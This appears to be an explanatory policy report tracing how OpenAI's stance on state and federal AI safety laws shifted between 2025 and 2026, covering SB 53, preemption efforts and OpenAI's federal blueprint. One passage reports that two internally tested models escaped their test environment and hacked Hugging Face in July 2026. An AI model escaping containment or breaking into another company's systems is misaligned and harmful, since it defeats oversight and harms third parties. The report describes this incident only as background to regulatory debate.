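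The practical difference was smaller for frontier safety laws. OpenAI's partnership was voluntary, so both proposals would have displaced state rules without replacing them with binding federal safety rules.

### The case for a single set of rules

The argument against a patchwork of state laws is strongest for frontier models. A developer offers one model nationwide and cannot easily train a separate version for each state. If it follows the strictest state's rules everywhere, that state's legislators set policy for people in other states, who cannot vote them out.

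Small companies may suffer most from a patchwork of state AI laws. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Cruz that a patchwork gives more power to large technology companies with "armies of lawyers", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Budd, Commerce Committee Colleagues Highlight Need to Bolster U.S. leadership*. Jutta Williams, who has worked on compliance for 25 years, told Field that fragmented regulation brings cost and confusion without progress.

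Supporters also hoped Congress would use the pause to write a national framework, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. The idea of a "learning period" seems to go back to a May 2024 post by Thierer, and Cruz cited the 1998 moratorium on internet taxes as a precedent.

### The objections and the replies

According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the moratorium's opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states. Many of the Republicans objected on states' rights grounds, and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, pointed to AI child-safety rules he had signed.

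Fox Rothschild's *Six State Attorney Generals Object to Proposed AI Enforcement Moratorium* (2025) reports that six attorneys general, including California's, wrote to Senate leaders on June 23 that fears of a patchwork were overstated because states work together and build on one another's laws. They added that privacy risks from AI could not wait a decade for federal action. Rossen's remarks partly support them. He called the patchwork of state privacy laws "not ideal" but "manageable" because the laws had come to share concepts. He doubted that AI laws would converge similarly because states interpret AI so differently.

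The Obsolete investigation asked supporters for examples of state AI laws that required a company to do incompatible things. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group, replied that state legislation used 57 different definitions of AI, but he gave no example of a direct conflict. Even laws that appear to conflict may be compatible. Colorado requires companies to keep hiring data so that they can prove they did not discriminate, while California lets people have their data deleted, but California makes an exception for data that another law requires a company to keep. The number of definitions still matters, because a company that can comply with all 57 may have to pay lawyers to interpret each one.

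Civil society groups argued that the patchwork was mostly hypothetical. States had adopted just over 75 of the year's AI bills by June, according to a count Field obtained from the National Conference of State Legislatures. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute called the existing laws a "laundry list of targeted rules" against the worst actors. The consumer group Public Citizen estimated that the moratorium would preempt more than 200 state laws. That figure suggests that people could have lost many protections, but also that companies already had many state laws to follow.

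Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed with much of the case for simpler rules but opposed the moratorium. In a *New York Times* op-ed on June 5, he called it "far too blunt an instrument" for such a fast-changing technology. Without a federal plan, he wrote, the country would have neither state action nor a national policy. He proposed a federal transparency standard under which leading developers would publish how they test for and address catastrophic risks.

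Supporters could answer that states would keep their general laws on fraud and discrimination, and that Congress could end the pause early by passing its own framework. The point about general laws is reasonable for many familiar harms but much weaker for frontier safety, where the state bills would have created duties that general law lacked, such as publishing a safety plan before an accident happens.

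The second reply depends on Congress acting, and companies that already had relief from state law would have had less reason to press Congress to act. Representative Jay Obernolte, one of the moratorium's main backers in the House, recognized the problem in February, when he said "we can't preempt something with nothing". Altman had told the Senate he wanted one federal framework, but the moratorium would have suspended state laws whether or not Congress wrote one.

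## How has OpenAI's position on state laws changed since July 2025?

OpenAI moved from seeking relief from state AI safety laws to endorsing several of them, and in August 2026 it asked California to make one stricter. It also came to favor mandatory federal rules over a voluntary partnership. It preferred a single federal standard throughout.

### The August 2025 letter and SB 53

Six weeks after the Senate vote, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Governor Newsom to treat frontier developers as compliant with California law if they signed the European Union's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. The Code helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the EU's AI Act. Lehane also wanted to exempt smaller developers from rules that large companies could bear more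 easily.

This would have given OpenAI much of what it had sought in March without an act of Congress, because a state can decide what counts as compliance with its own laws. OpenAI had already committed to working with CAISI and announced that it would sign the EU code, so it would have qualified almost at once. Lehane wrote that the code's requirements resembled many that California was considering, which makes the European option fairly reasonable. The federal option was weaker because, if California had required developers to publish safety plans, a company could have met that duty through a CAISI agreement that didn't involve publishing anything.

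In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, newsletter writer nomadsvagabonds argued that preemption is justifiable only when the federal standard protects people at least as well as state law does, and that OpenAI had set out no coherent principles for a federal law. The criticism was fair in 2025, though OpenAI answered part of it in June 2026.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The law protects whistleblowers and requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI opposed it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) calls it a law that OpenAI "once opposed", but Mintz (2025) wrote that the leading AI labs did not publicly oppose its passage. Both could be right if OpenAI tried to soften the bill without campaigning against it. Lehane's letter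 fits that description, since he neither named SB 53 nor asked for a veto.

By February 2026 Lehane was praising SB 53. His Fox News op-ed, *AI raises the stakes for national security* (Lehane, 2026), called it and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul had signed in December, "landmark" legislation. He wrote that the two states were helping to create a national standard "alongside, and not instead of, state action". He still wanted Washington to set the rules for the most powerful systems, and compared those rules to federal car safety standards. Car makers cannot opt out of those standards, so the comparison suggests binding rules, whereas OpenAI's March partnership was voluntary.

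### The December 2025 executive order

Between the letter and the op-ed, the White House tried to act against state laws without Congress. President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, after an early draft had leaked and Congress had again failed to pass a moratorium (DLA Piper, *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation*, 2025). The order directs the Justice and Commerce departments, the FCC, the Federal Trade Commission and other agencies to act against state AI laws (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, 2025). It relies on enforcement and on federal funding, which the AI Action Plan had already proposed using to pressure states.

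Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) predicted that the order would have limited practical effect and advised companies to assume that states would keep passing and enforcing AI laws. OpenAI made the same assumption in its 2026 lobbying.

### Reverse federalism

Lehane named the new approach "reverse federalism" in May 2026, in an interview for Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. Under this approach, a few large states pass similar safety laws, which in practice become a national standard because developers sell the same models everywhere. Congress can later adopt that standard as federal law. California and New York were the first states to pass such laws, and OpenAI had just endorsed a bill in a third state, Illinois's SB 315.

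Lehane told Politico that his model was data privacy, where technology lobbyists had secured nearly identical laws in many states while Congress passed nothing. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as gifts to the industry, partly because they did not let people sue over violations. Lehane said OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules this time.

The Illinois bill partly supports him. It requires outside audits of developers, which California's law does not require and New York had dropped from its bill. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group that has clashed with OpenAI, told Politico that the company had weakened the New York bill by pressing Hochul to align it with California's law. But he had expected OpenAI to oppose audits in Illinois too, and was pleasantly surprised when it endorsed them.

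In a July post, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) listed the measures states should copy: published safety frameworks and risk assessments, incident reporting, and independent audits. He warned that adding much more would bring "policy creep" and a patchwork of state laws. He also thought states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts with access to classified systems.

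Asking every state to pass the same law conflicts somewhat with letting states experiment. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier rules, found that moderate state bills had become law while the strictest had failed, and concluded that states were useful places to test federal policy. They are less useful as testing grounds if they adopt only the elements on Lehane's list.

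### What the June 2026 blueprint would require

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated June 2, was much more detailed than the March submission. It proposed a federal law that would build on the three state laws. Developers would have to:

- assess severe risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI, and put safeguards in place
- publish their safety frameworks and reports on how they apply them
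- hire an independent auditor every year, if they are large
- report critical safety incidents involving deployed models
- protect unreleased models from theft
- protect whistleblowers

Companies that failed to comply would face "enforceable consequences", though OpenAI did not say what they would be or which agency would impose them. It also wrote that liability rules should not give companies blanket protection. In March 2025 it had asked for "liability protections" as a reward for cooperating.

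The most capable models would also need a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then recommend changes. It could not approve or block a release. If CAISI found that a model could help someone make a pathogen, for instance, the developer could reject the recommended fix and release the model anyway, but would have to publish the finding and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

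OpenAI wanted Congress to preempt state laws "that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks" once this federal framework was in place. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would therefore probably be preempted, even though OpenAI had endorsed all three. So would stricter state laws, such as one that let a state forbid the release of a dangerous model. States would keep authority over matters such as electricity, AI education and the protection of young people.

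The blueprint also puts unusual emphasis on recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI development. OpenAI wanted CAISI to find ways to measure it, and developers to share their own measurements and undergo periodic assessments by certified outside organizations.

### Objections to the blueprint

A common objection was about timing. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, pointed out that Congress could enact preemption quickly, while agreed tests for loss of control and a supply of certified assessors would take years to develop. State law could disappear before the federal system worked. OpenAI's condition that the framework be "in place" prevents this only if it means a working system, not just an enacted statute.

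The institute also noted that a deadline weakens mandatory evaluation when CAISI is short of staff. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a stricter system in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed its tests.

Others thought OpenAI was right to deny CAISI that power. Dean Ball called the proposal reasonable because testing by a civilian agency, mostly outside classified settings, would not become a licensing system. The blogger thezvi, who quoted Ball in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, liked much of OpenAI's document but worried that Congress would weaken already modest state rules, that federal officials might not enforce them, and that preemption could stop states from acting on any frontier risk. He suggested preempting only state provisions that duplicate federal ones.

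On June 12, the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw public access, according to the Institute for Law & AI. This complicated the argument about blocking, because the government could evidently stop a model without giving CAISI a veto. The CAISI process would at least have given developers written rules and a timetable.

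Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* made the more basic criticism that no law or proposal at the time required a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. OpenAI's blueprint calls for "appropriate safeguards", but the developer would still decide whether to release a model.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the September statement

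In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, and no state disclosure rule applied, according to Constantin. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, such as conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. They would also need stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

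Constantin reports that OpenAI was the first major lab to ask for changes to California's SB 53. OpenAI's June blueprint had much the same gap as the law, since its incident-reporting proposal covered only deployed models. OpenAI was therefore also correcting its own earlier position.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on September 9, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. The rules would apply to the handful of labs with the most capable systems and exempt start-ups. He urged Congress to act before it adjourned and expected OpenAI to support bills that materially raised safety standards, even if they were imperfect. He wrote that until Congress acted, states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar".

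He also endorsed four California bills awaiting Newsom's decision. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors. SB 1119 would require chatbot companies to protect children and teenagers, and AB 1864 would require companies that make synthetic genes or the equipment for making them to follow federal screening standards.

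Most of the bills OpenAI endorsed place few demands on OpenAI itself. AB 1864 regulates other industries, and the bills on assessors and auditors mostly regulate the people who would check AI companies. SB 1119 is the exception. Newsom signed the chatbot legislation the next day as Adam's Law, named after a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that the law makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output. Even so, supporting a child-safety law did not contradict the March submission, because its preemption clause had never covered chatbots.

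| | March 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary partnership | Mandatory evaluations, audits and incident reports | Mandatory national rules, with voluntary industry standards in the meantime |
| State laws that fall | Laws on frontier model security, for companies in the partnership | Laws on the same frontier safety risks, once a federal framework exists | None specified; states should keep acting until Congress does |
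| What replaces them | Voluntary standards | A federal law based on three state laws, plus CAISI evaluations | The June framework, plus notice to victims of break-ins during development |
| Who enforces | Nobody; the Commerce Department and AI czar oversee the partnership | CAISI evaluates but cannot block; no agency named for penalties | States for now; no federal enforcer named |

Lehane did not mention preemption in the September statement, but OpenAI had not dropped its preference for one federal standard. He pointed readers to the blueprint as the path to a federal framework and wrote that the company would rather have independent assessments required at the federal level than under a state law such as SB 813.

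### Why did OpenAI change its position?

OpenAI attributes the change to its models becoming more capable. Lehane wrote that the company had not endorsed some of the four California bills before and had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities". This is plausible for August and September, because the break-in exposed a specific gap and OpenAI asked California to close it. It explains less of the earlier change, since Lehane was praising SB 53 in February and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill in May, months before the break-in.

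Defeat in Congress explains that period better. Politico called reverse federalism a "backup strategy", and Lehane gave a similar account. He said California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate AI anyway, so OpenAI saw a chance to get from them "the standards that we originally called for at the federal level". In his 2025 LinkedIn post on the moratorium, he had also left the method open, writing that he supported "the goal of a strong, national approach" and would "take direction from Congress" on how to reach it.

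However, a tactical retreat does not easily explain why OpenAI accepted audits in Illinois or asked for a tougher version of California's SB 53. If it had wanted only the lightest uniform rules, it could have defended the California law as it stood. OpenAI may have supported strict rules because they could hurt its competitors more. An expert told Fortune (2026) that preventing harm might be only part of why OpenAI asked for the changes.

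Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, offers a third interpretation, that OpenAI has always aimed to be the one "who holds the pen". There is good evidence that it sought influence wherever rules were being made. Lehane told Politico that OpenAI had been particularly successful in working through the governors of California and New York, although Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one party had engineered his decisions. OpenAI also negotiated over Adam's Law. In September it hired three more people for state policy work, according to Curi (2026), in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*. But most large companies try to shape the laws that govern them, so this interpretation does little to explain why OpenAI began asking for stricter ones.

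The most likely explanation combines the first two. OpenAI turned to the states because preemption failed in Congress, and the events of mid-2026 then led it to ask for more.

### Greg Brockman's super PAC

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally donated tens of millions of dollars to Leading the Future, which opposed state AI laws, according to Forlini. The group is a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Politico reported that it had spent well over $1 million to defeat the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act in a race for the House of Representatives.

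That money is evidence of Brockman's political aims, but it does not establish company policy. Commentators sometimes treat the two as the same, as thezvi did when he referred to "the PACs it [OpenAI] supports". The distinction matters because the positions partly conflict. OpenAI supported the RAISE Act while a group funded by its president tried to keep the law's sponsor out of Congress. The positions also overlap on preemption, as Stan reports that Leading the Future wants a national framework that overrides state rules. State legislators can reasonably ask OpenAI about the spending, but the spending does not prove that the company's endorsements were insincere.

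### Preemption in Congress in 2026

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but leave in place states' general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The administration argued that AI development is inherently interstate, so states should not regulate it.

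Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in early June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would preempt state laws on model development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. Lehane called the draft "a productive step forward" in July but did not formally endorse it.

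On July 23 Obernolte introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and catastrophic risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill is close to OpenAI's blueprint in substance, but its preemption is narrower. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, reports that it would displace state rules on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, with exceptions that include general law and the protection of minors. OpenAI's wording would probably displace a state law that let officials block a dangerous release, but such a law might survive the FRONTIER Act.

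The same commentary identifies a drafting problem in the bill, which does not make preemption depend on the new federal duties. If a court struck down the federal transparency requirements, states would still be unable to enforce their own, and the result would resemble a permanent moratorium on state regulation of those subjects.

Representative Sam Liccardo proposed a bill that would protect a company from liability under state law for a particular risk if CAISI found that its model met the industry's best safety practices. OpenAI's March 2025 proposal did not require companies to meet a safety standard in exchange for relief from state law.

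Opponents were still resisting federal preemption in late November 2026. EPIC, a privacy group, had contested every attempt at it since the December 2025 order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). None of the preemption bills had become law by early December. SB 53 remained in force, and New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect in 2027.
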